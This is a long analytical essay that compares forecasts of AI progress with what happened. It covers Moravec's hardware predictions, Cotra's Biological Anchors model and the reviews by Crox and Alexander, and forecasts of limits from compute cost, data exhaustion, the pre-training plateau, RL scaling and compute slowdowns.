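| 1978 | Brain-scale power for $10 million | 2000 | About right: in 2004, $6 million bought ten times as much |
| 1978 | Brain-scale power for a year's salary | 1998 | Missed: expensive workstations reached 1e8 operations a second in the mid-1990s |
| 1978 | "Truly smart machines" | 2010 | Missed |
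| 1988 | 1e13 operations a second for $10,000 | 2020 to 2030 | Met early |
| 1991 | Robots with a reptile's senses and movement | 2001 | Missed |
| 1998 | 1e14 operations a second for $1,000 | About 2030 | Not yet due |

Moravec's forecasts were much more accurate for computer hardware than for machine intelligence. The V100 graphics chip, released in 2017 at about $10,000, performs up to 1e14 operations a second, ten times what he had expected for that price by 2020 or 2030. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of interview questions on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, calls his 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate".

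The 1991 prediction shows that computing power can grow as expected without a matching gain in ability. Moravec expected computing power to grow a thousandfold in a decade. He reports in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that the computers in research robots did go from 1 million to 1 billion instructions a second during the 1990s. But in 2004 he compared the computers in his company's robot vehicles, which had about that much power, to the brain of a guppy.

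Sources disagree about the date Moravec forecast for human-level AI in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) gives 2028, the point where two lines cross on his graph, while Scott Alexander's first review of Cotra's report says that Moravec predicted it by 2010. The two dates probably assume computers at different prices. Moravec's *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) says that the computing power a dollar buys had long grown 1,000-fold every 20 years, so a $10 million supercomputer would reach a given speed 20 years before a $10,000 machine. Supercomputers passed 1e13 operations a second in the early 2000s, but human-level AI did not follow by 2010.

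His estimate of the brain's speed also rose, from 1e12 operations a second in 1974 to 1e13 in 1988 and 1e14 in 1998. Although he raised the target speed tenfold and lowered the target price tenfold between 1988 and 1998, the date stayed near 2030 because computing had become cheaper faster than before. In *When will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he expected affordable machines to match human intellectual abilities by the 2020s.

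John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and Moravec's adviser, had objected to the method from the start. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times more powerful. Such a computer would perform about 1e15 operations a second, roughly as many as a single H100 chip. He also thought that the computers of 1976 might be enough with good programming, but nothing since has supported that view.

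Moravec has since accepted part of the first objection. He told New York magazine in 2026 that his forecast was more or less on track. But according to Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克* (2026), he also admitted that he had expected programmers to build advanced AI from hand-written modules and had not foreseen how quickly neural networks would learn the same abilities from data.

Moravec had also estimated only the computation needed to run a brain. A machine that performs 1e13 operations a second would take 32 years to do as much computation as a brain of that speed does while growing up, but about 1.6 million years to perform the 5e26 FLOP that xAI used to train Grok 4, a leading model. So even if his estimate of the brain was right, cheap brain-speed hardware couldn't produce human-level AI by itself.

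### How Biological Anchors arrives at a date

Cotra's forecast, usually called Biological Anchors, estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI. She began with six estimates of how much computation this would take with 2020 methods. One of these "anchors" is based on the computation in a human lifetime of learning, adjusted for the inefficiency of machines, and another on the computation done over the course of evolution.

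Three other anchors assume a neural network that takes about as much computation to run as a brain. They differ in how long the network must act before its performance can be judged, which ranges from seconds to years. Longer waits increase the computation needed for training because the network needs more experience for each piece of feedback. The sixth anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

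Cotra then let these requirements fall as algorithms improved. For each anchor she chose a halving time and a cap on the total improvement possible this century. In simplified form, the requirement after t years is

R × 2^(−t/h), but never less than R ÷ 10^c,

where R is the requirement in 2020, h is the halving time in years and c is the cap in orders of magnitude. The last two columns below show when progress would reach the cap, first at Cotra's halving times and then at the threefold yearly gain that Epoch AI measured for language models in 2024.

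| Anchor | FLOP needed in 2020 | Halving time | Cap, in orders of magnitude | Cap reached at Cotra's rate | Cap reached at 3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1e28 | 3.5 years | 2 | 2043 | 2024 |
| Network, short wait | 1e31 | 3 years | 2 | 2040 | 2024 |
| Genome | 3e33 | 3 years | 3 | 2050 | 2026 |
| Network, medium wait | 3e34 | 2 years | 3 | 2040 | 2026 |
| Network, long wait | 1e38 | 2 years | 4 | 2047 | 2028 |
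| Evolution | 1e41 | 2 years | 5 | 2053 | 2030 |

She allowed more improvement for the anchors that require more compute, presumably because a very wasteful method is easier to improve. Her caps on improvement are small compared with the 9 to 15 orders of magnitude that Forethought later estimated. The lifetime anchor can fall only to 1e26 FLOP by 2100, which is 100 times the usual estimate for a human upbringing, so under her assumptions AI will not learn as efficiently as people do this century.

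The other half of the calculation is how much computation a developer can afford, which is the money available multiplied by the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Cotra forecast both. Each anchor was a range of possible requirements, so for every year she could calculate the chance that the requirement had become affordable. She averaged these chances across the anchors, giving more weight to the ones she found plausible, and the average reached 50% around 2050.

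Cotra wrote that, of her four main inputs, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of ImageNet models, which found a halving time of 16 months. They also reported that the time needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Christiano estimated that the halving times in an older study of six areas of computing ranged from 13 to 36 months.

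Cotra chose slower rates than most of this evidence suggested, with halving times of 2 to 3.5 years, for two reasons. Researchers could work directly on a benchmark such as ImageNet, whereas nobody could yet test a new method on a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate progress in vision, language and movement. Both arguments are reasonable, but Cotra recognised that her choice of rate was a judgement and expected many readers to want a different one.

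### How the inputs compare with the record

Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model included the possibility that AI systems would speed up AI research before they could do every job. It forecast full automation of the economy around 2040. John Crox updated the model's inputs in 2025, and Scott Alexander used that work to review Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). The table gives Alexander's figures for yearly growth, except for the physical computation forecast, which is implied by his other two forecasts.

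| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest training runs | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Training efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The forecast for effective compute and the measured growth in physical computation are both 3.6 by coincidence. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of computation, but did not account for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year, compared with a measured 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this input accounts for about three quarters of the error in effective compute.

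Crox's own comparison shows a larger forecasting error, with effective compute forecast to grow about 2.5-fold a year and measured to grow 12-fold. The two reviews largely agree about algorithms. Software improves by roughly 25% a year in the standard settings of Davidson's online model, close to Alexander's 30%, and both reviews use a measured gain of threefold a year. They differ on physical computation. The settings Crox examined imply growth of about twofold a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the table. For measured growth, Crox uses four- to fivefold and Alexander uses 3.6-fold.

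The measured rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain too. Cotra's calculation needed the total rate at which the required computation fell, whether because of algorithms or data. Byrnes's estimate of 30% a year matches her forecast almost exactly, but it covers learning algorithms alone, and the total rate was probably higher. For example, the small language model nanochat suggests a gain of 1.9-fold a year. Cotra's rate was therefore very likely too low, but perhaps by less than the comparison of 30% with 200% implies.

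Alexander attributes the error to the choice of task. AlexNet's score was an easy target by 2020, and algorithms improve faster on hard tasks, where there is more room for improvement. Cotra had instead expected progress to be slower on a transformative task than on a simple benchmark. Another possible explanation is that the training runs differed in size, since the largest known efficiency gains grow with scale.

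If the threefold rate is right and has continued, it is also evidence that some of Cotra's caps were too low. By 2024, progress would have used up the two orders of magnitude she allowed for the lifetime anchor and the short-wait network, and by 2026 it would have used up the three orders she allowed for two others. But Epoch AI measured that rate on language models from 2012 to 2023, so applying it to later years and to a transformative model is an extrapolation.

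Crox made three changes to Davidson's model before it gave 2030 for full automation, but Alexander attributes that date to the first change alone. Crox first replaced the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's numbers, which moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. He then reduced the computation required for full automation from 1e36 FLOP to 2e32 FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms, which moved it to late 2028. After he allowed for growth to slow as training runs became very expensive, his average date was 2030.

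The second change is based on Crox's judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, though he thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible. He kept Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude of effective compute. The 2030 date therefore depends on both measured growth and a new guess about the distance, and only the measured growth is evidence about the old forecast's accuracy.

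None of the predicted dates has arrived yet. Cotra's median was around 2050, Davidson's date was about 2040 and Crox's average was 2030. Crox's fastest scenario, in which AI can do every task by the end of 2026, will be the first that anyone can check. When Alexander says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, he is comparing Cotra's forecast with current forecasts, which could also be wrong. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

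One part of Cotra's forecast can already be roughly tested. GPT-3 took about 1e23 FLOP to train in 2020. If effective compute has since grown 10.7-fold a year, the largest training runs reached the lifetime anchor's 1e28 FLOP around 2025. No AI system has yet had an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's, so this anchor's central value was probably too low, unless existing systems will have that impact later. Cotra gave this anchor only 5% of the weight.

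### Errors in distance and errors in rate

Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and transformative AI as about twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute. This counts growth in both hardware and software, unlike Forethought's twelve orders of magnitude, which are for software alone. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, crossing a distance of D orders of magnitude takes

D ÷ log10(g) years.

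At 3.6-fold a year, twelve orders of magnitude take 12 ÷ 0.556 = 21.6 years. At 10.7-fold a year, they take 12 ÷ 1.029 = 11.7 years. The table also shows how these times change if the estimated distance is wrong by two orders of magnitude in either direction.

| Growth in effective compute | 10 orders | 12 orders | 14 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year (forecast, from Crox) | 25.1 years | 30.2 years | 35.2 years |
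| 3.6-fold a year (forecast, from Alexander) | 18.0 years | 21.6 years | 25.2 years |
| 10.7-fold a year (measured, from Alexander) | 9.7 years | 11.7 years | 13.6 years |
| 12-fold a year (measured, from Crox) | 9.3 years | 11.1 years | 13.0 years |

With Alexander's rates, a hundredfold error in the distance moves the date by only two to four years, while the error in the growth rate moves it by ten years. The two measured rates, 10.7 and 12, give almost the same date.

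Changing one input at a time shows where the ten years come from.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in physical computation | Years for 12 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold, as forecast | 2.8-fold | 21.6 |
| 1.68-fold, from ImageNet | 2.8-fold | 18.0 |
| 3.0-fold, from language models | 2.8-fold | 13.1 |
| 3.0-fold, from language models | 3.6-fold | 11.7 |

Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than had been measured on ImageNet, which added three to four years to the forecast. The ImageNet rate was itself well below the one Epoch AI later measured for language models, and relying on it added another five years. Faster growth in physical computation explains only the remaining year and a half.

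Distance matters much more when the errors are larger or growth is slower. The lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 23 years to close at 3.6-fold annual growth and nearly 13 at 10.7-fold. Alexander found that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so removing every anchor except the one for a brain-sized network with a wait of hours to days barely changes the result. That finding depends on Cotra's weights, and someone who believed only in the evolution anchor would get a far later date.

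In another example, Crox's update lowered the estimate of required computation by 3.7 orders of magnitude. That change alone moved the date in Davidson's model from 2040 to 2032, a larger shift than the change in growth rates produced alone. At the original rate of 2.5-fold a year, growth of 3.7 orders of magnitude takes about nine years. So a forecaster can treat the distance as a minor input only after establishing that growth is fast.

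The limit on software efficiency also matters more when progress is fast. The medium-wait network needed 3e34 FLOP with 2020 methods, 11.5 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. If efficiency rises threefold and physical computation 3.6-fold a year, a developer would reach that requirement in 11 years, in 2031. But if Cotra's cap of three orders of magnitude is correct, efficiency stops improving after about six years, and physical computation has to supply the other 8.5 orders, which takes until 2035. At her own slower rate, efficiency would not have reached the cap until 2040, about when the requirement became affordable, so the cap would have made almost no difference.

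All these calculations assume constant growth, which is unlikely to last. Cotra expected spending growth to slow after an initial surge, because no company can spend more than a modest share of the economy on one training run. This is one reason her median was around 2050 rather than 2042, the date that 21.6 years of steady growth would give.

### The main criticisms

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that comparisons with the brain are almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. He reasoned that brains and AI systems use computation in different ways, so the amount one needs doesn't determine how much the other needs. Yudkowsky wrote that even if Moravec had known the brain's speed exactly, Moravec would not have known how much intelligence programmers could get from a computer of that speed. McCarthy had made much the same objection in 1976. Yudkowsky expected AI researchers to find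 a new approach to which Cotra's estimates of model size and training data would be irrelevant.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that the estimates are still useful as a soft upper bound. He argued that if a brute-force method would work with a given amount of computation, then by the time that much is affordable, somebody will probably have succeeded with that method or one that needs less computation. Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence in his original essay, objecting that the method might not work at any scale. He suspected that a larger version of GPT-3, trained in the same way, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4.

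The evidence so far supports Karnofsky on this point. Alexander notes that no new approach has replaced deep learning and that its scaling trends have mostly held, although developers have added new kinds of training and now let models use more computation on each answer. But a forecast defended as an upper bound shouldn't also serve as the most likely date. Cotra thought her method would tend to give dates too early in the short run and too late in the long run, and recommended reading the result as a rough central estimate.

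Yudkowsky was probably right that the forecast date was too late. He reasoned that AI would arrive before 2050 either way, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would have thirty years to find something better. Alexander credits this argument but points out that forecasts have shortened because of deep learning, not a new approach.

Yudkowsky also noted that Cotra's date fitted Platt's law, a joke that forecasters always place human-level AI thirty years away. Karnofsky didn't think past forecasts followed this pattern closely, and Moravec's don't either. Moravec placed human-level AI 10 years away in 1976, 32 years away in 1978, and between 22 and 42 years away in 1988, depending on the machine. Karnofsky added that "a few decades away" may have been a correct forecast for a few decades. He considered Moravec's 1988 forecast impressive compared with the common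 view at the time that human-level AI was nowhere near.

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued more narrowly that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue, since with enough growth in computing even the evolution anchor eventually becomes affordable. Alexander replies that every forecast has such background assumptions, and that transformative AI now looks likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down. Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the weak input, depended on a single paper about image classifiers. The calculation above supports his broader point that the result depends on one or two numbers, since correcting algorithmic progress alone removes more than eight of the ten years.

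Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, criticised how Cotra handled uncertainty. She gave a wide range for the computation required in 2020, but used single values for the halving time of computing prices and the rate of algorithmic progress. This made the model's forecasts look more certain than they should have. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

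Ranges would have helped only if Cotra had made them wide enough. The halving times in the studies she consulted ranged from 13 to 36 months. If physical computation grew 2.8-fold a year, twelve orders of magnitude would take between 17 and 22 years at those rates. The threefold gain a year measured later corresponds to a halving time of less than eight months, shorter than any in those studies. To include it, she would have had to assume that future measurements might differ greatly from all the existing ones. Hobbhahn predicted faster algorithmic progress than Cotra had, but he had two more years of data.

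Cotra published a spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own values. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, recalls changing each input at the time to what he thought was more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky took this as a sign of bad method, arguing that if the same model can produce 2030 or 2050, people may be choosing inputs to match a date they already believe. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that intuition was still central.

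## Forecasts that deep learning was near its limits, and how they turned out

While Cotra was estimating when developers could afford to train transformative AI, other researchers argued that deep learning would soon become too expensive to improve. Later forecasts gave other reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of training text or poor returns on newer kinds of training. Most of these forecasts describe a limit on one technique, so they were correct only if developers failed to find another technique in time.

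### The price of a lower error rate

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, gathered 1,058 papers on five tasks, including image classification and translation. For each task they plotted the error rates of published models against computation, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line. Such a line means that

computation = constant × (1/error)^a.

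For ImageNet, a was 9 when they counted the operations in one pass through the network, and about 14 when they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time. Halving the error would therefore take about 500 times as much computation by the first measure and about 16,000 times as much by the second. They argued that a could in theory be as low as 4. Halving the error takes at least four times as many examples, and the model has to grow in step with the data, so training takes at least 4 × 4 = 16 times as much computation.

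They extended the lines to lower error rates and concluded that progress "along current lines" was rapidly becoming unsustainable, but gave no date. Thompson and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 with 1,527 papers. The table gives both sets of projections for the easier of the two targets on each test.

| Test and target error | Error in 2020 | Projected in 2020 | Error in 2022 | Projected in 2022 |
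|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5% | 11.5% | 1e28 FLOP, $100 billion | 9.0% | 1e26 FLOP, $1 billion |
| COCO (finding objects in photographs), 30% | 46.7% | 1e32 FLOP, $1e15 | 38.7% | 1e23 FLOP, $1 million |
| CoNLL (finding names in text), 2% | 6.5% | 1e52 FLOP, $1e35 | 5.4% | 1e39 FLOP, $1e22 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage), 2% | 4.6% | 1e24 FLOP, $10 million | 9.4% | 1e29 FLOP, $1 trillion |
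| English to French translation, 30% | 54.4% | 1e32 FLOP, $1e15 | 53.6% | no estimate |

The projected computation for COCO fell by nine orders of magnitude in two years, without a matching improvement in the efficiency of object detection. The 2020 line was nearly flat, with *a* around 50, so a small change in its slope changed the projection enormously. On that line, cutting the error from 46.7% to 38.7% would take several thousand times as much computation. On the 2022 line, reaching 38.7% takes a tenth of the computation that reaching 46.7% took on the 2020 line. The SQuAD figures rose, probably because the update used a stricter measure that gives no credit for partly correct answers.

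No model had met any of these targets by 2022. For ImageNet, CodeSOTA's unofficial leaderboard, *The Benchmark that Changed Everything*, still lists a score of 91.0% from May 2022 as the record, so the 5% error target seems to remain unmet on the original labels. But Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the test photographs and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A model that always answered correctly could therefore score at most about 88%. The record holder must have reproduced some of the mistakes, and a model with 5% error would have to reproduce more than half of them.

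Models may already have reached the target if they are scored against better labels. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, by Peychev, Müller and colleagues, reports that leading models exceed 95% accuracy under newer labels and scoring rules. The labels of Volkov and colleagues give a smaller gain, raising the scores of models trained on labelled photographs by at most 1.2%. If the higher scores are right, reaching the target cost far less than the $100 billion projected in 2020, because a model with 9% error on the original labels takes about 1e23 FLOP and $1 million according to the 2022 line.

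Other targets may be out of reach for any method. People score 91.2% on SQuAD by the more lenient measure, so an error of 2% requires much closer agreement with the answer key than people achieve. The translation test compares a program's output with a reference translation, so even an excellent translator loses points for choosing different words. Unlike the Chinchilla scaling law, the formula has no term for irreducible error, so it projects a finite amount of computation even for a target that can't be reached. A huge projected amount can therefore reflect a flaw in the test.

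Thompson and colleagues distinguished current methods from all possible methods. They wrote that developers would need more efficient algorithms or a different kind of machine learning, and they saw room for improvement between the measured and theoretical exponents. They estimated that three years of algorithmic improvement had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, better algorithms alone would make up the missing five orders of magnitude for ImageNet by 2035, although they doubted that the rate applied to the most accurate models.

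The forecasters were right that computation would keep growing, but they expected its cost to stop developers sooner than it did. Grok 4's training run used five times the 1e26 FLOP that the 2022 update projected for the ImageNet target. Several companies will spend that much on a language model they can sell to millions of people, though none would do so for a slight improvement in labeling photographs.

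### Running out of text

In 2022 researchers at Epoch AI forecast that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text, such as books and news articles, before 2026. In the 2024 revision of their paper, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), they expected developers to use up all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, with a median estimate of 2028.

The revision took account of two findings from 2023. Carefully filtered web pages could train a better model than hand-picked sources, so the distinction between high-quality text and the rest of the web mattered less. Developers could also train on the same text several times with little loss. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web pages in search engines held 510 trillion tokens. They thought that 10% to 40% of this was good enough to use, and that repetition could make it worth three to five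 times as much. With values from the middle of those ranges,

510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, a fortyfold increase would take 4.2 years, until 2028. The full model also allowed for slower growth in computation, but projected nearly the same growth in training sets until 2030.

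The first forecast's date has passed, and language models have kept improving. The forecast was wrong mainly about how much text developers could use. It is too early to judge the revised forecast. Patel's estimate that leading models now train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens is too broad to show how much of the stock is left. As another rough check, training a model on the whole stock at the usual 20 tokens per parameter would take 5e28 FLOP, about 100 times as much as Grok 4. Developers often train smaller models on more text because these are cheaper to run. At five times the usual ratio, they would exhaust the stock about a year earlier, at 6e27 FLOP.

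Even then, training could continue on other data. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Repeatedly training models on such text can make them worse, but the approach works well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answers. Using private messages and social media posts would violate people's privacy and delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half. People could also be paid to write, but producing 70 trillion words a year would take 10 million full-time typists and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

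The researchers thought developers would probably overcome the shortage. They forecast how long developers could keep enlarging training sets with public human text, not how much a model could learn from that text with a better method or from other data.

### The plateau in pre-training

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pre-training a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. OpenAI scaled it up another tenfold for GPT-4.5 in 2025, but soon retired that model.

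A model can disappoint even when the scaling law holds. Under the original Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in computation removes only about 30% of the avoidable loss. The formula had encouraged developers to build larger models, but it also implied that each further improvement would require much more computation than the last.

Developers put more of their effort into reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems with answers that a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. OpenAI had already announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. RL had taught it to work through a problem at length before answering, so a developer could also improve its results by letting it think for longer. The plateau, to the extent it was real, affected one technique, and its replacement was available before most people had heard about the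 problem.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the replacement, reinforcement learning (RL), was also close to a limit. He used two charts OpenAI had published of o1's scores on a mathematics contest. Letting the model reason 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing RL training 100-fold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for RL training is half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude, and going from 20% to 80% would need a 10,000-fold increase in RL training. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, followed roughly the same line.

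Ord then compared both with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pre-training compute, and other researchers had estimated that matching such a step at inference takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Matching it through RL would again take twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, which is a millionfold increase in RL compute.

| Kind of computation | Increase for 20% to 80% on the contest | Increase for one GPT-sized step |
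|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | not estimated | 100-fold |
| Inference | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
| RL | 10,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

Scaling up RL had added little to the cost of training because developers started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in RL between o1 and o3 raised the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. But xAI's launch video suggested that Grok 4 had used as much computation for RL as for pre-training. At that level, the next tenfold increase in RL makes the whole training run 5.5 times larger, and each later one makes it almost ten times larger. A millionfold increase would mean replacing each of Grok 4's 200,000 chips with five data centres, and running them would take five years' worth of the world's electricity. Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

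The millionfold figure is uncertain. Ord read the slopes from charts of one company's models, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of the original charts. The conversion from pre-training to inference is also uncertain, and *GATE*'s range for it would put the required increase in RL anywhere from 10,000-fold to 100 million-fold. The practical conclusion is more reliable than the figure, because even a 10,000-fold increase would be extremely expensive once RL makes up half of a training run.

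Ord's conclusion is about RL as developers practised it in 2025. He explains the poor returns partly by how little a model learns from each attempt, and estimates that RL gives it less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training does. The same estimate could be evidence that RL is very wasteful and so has room to improve, but it doesn't show whether anyone can remove the waste.

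### What a rising score can show

Progress did not visibly slow in the following year. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, slightly above the trend of 14 points a year that Epoch AI reported in September 2026 for the previous two years.

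These scores are evidence against forecasts that AI as a whole would stall by 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about efficiency. In OpenAI's chart, the same o1 model scores 20%, or 80% when it thinks for longer using 100 times as much computation. Its parameters and software are the same in both cases.

Ord expected capabilities to keep rising as developers paid for longer reasoning, so the index could keep rising at the same pace even if he is right about RL. The index doesn't record how much computation went into each score, so it can't show whether a gain came from more computation or greater efficiency.

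### Could slower growth in computation slow algorithms?

Developers responded to these limits by changing techniques, much as chip designers did when they reached supposed physical limits. A better argument for a slowdown is that finding and using new techniques takes growing amounts of computation, and that this growth can't last.

This case rests partly on evidence that the largest efficiency gains depend on scale. The computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this growth may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms. At that pace, an unchanged design appears to improve on LSTMs by 63% a year. The rate would fall to 28% if computation only about doubled each year, and to zero if it stopped growing. If they are right, a forecaster who assumes that algorithms will keep improving at the old rate after computation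 levels off is counting on gains that came from the growth in computation.

Experiments are the other part. Researchers have to test ideas on models large enough to reveal whether they work. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model around this requirement. They measured capability by the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that it doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. With the values that Whitfill and colleagues estimate or cite, the model is roughly

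growth of time horizon = 0.45 × (growth of training computation + growth of algorithms)

growth of algorithms = 0.95 × growth of computation for experiments.

If both kinds of computation grow half as fast, algorithms also improve half as fast, and the time horizon grows at half its old rate. When the researchers applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its spending on computation, they found that AI systems would not reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks until 2033, four years later than on the old trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years. When the model also included the number of human researchers, halving the growth of computation still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

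The model's main weakness is its most important assumption, that computation is the only input to research on algorithms. This rules out a large speed-up from AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the time horizon rose fairly regularly with training computation when the training method stayed the same. This result supports the model's first equation but is not evidence for the second.

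The historical record can't show whether the second equation is right either, because computation grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so progress that depends on computation looks the same as progress that depends only on time. Recent estimates have also weakened the assumption that the growth rate is constant. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and in May the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months for tasks that a system completes 80% of the time.

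Ho observed that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training computation. This is evidence against the first part of the case, but weaker evidence against the second, since developers may have used many more chips for experiments that year.

A real slowdown in computation would distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the time horizon is doubling every four months when the growth rate of all computation for research and training halves. The doubling time should rise to eight months if algorithms depend on computation as Whitfill and colleagues assume, but only to about five and a half months if algorithms keep improving at their old rate. Researchers would need to allow a year or two for existing ideas to reach finished models before checking.

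They could get some evidence before a slowdown by training a model with the same small amount of compute every year, say 1e18 FLOP, and measuring how much better it gets. Rapid improvement would count against the view that gains come mainly from larger runs. If AI systems made discoveries that work at every scale while using no more chips for experiments, that would count against the second part too. The case would grow stronger if small models hardly improved and new methods kept requiring larger experiments. OpenAI projects that its compute will grow at about the old rate until around 2028, so a slowdown, which would be the more decisive test, may be several years away.
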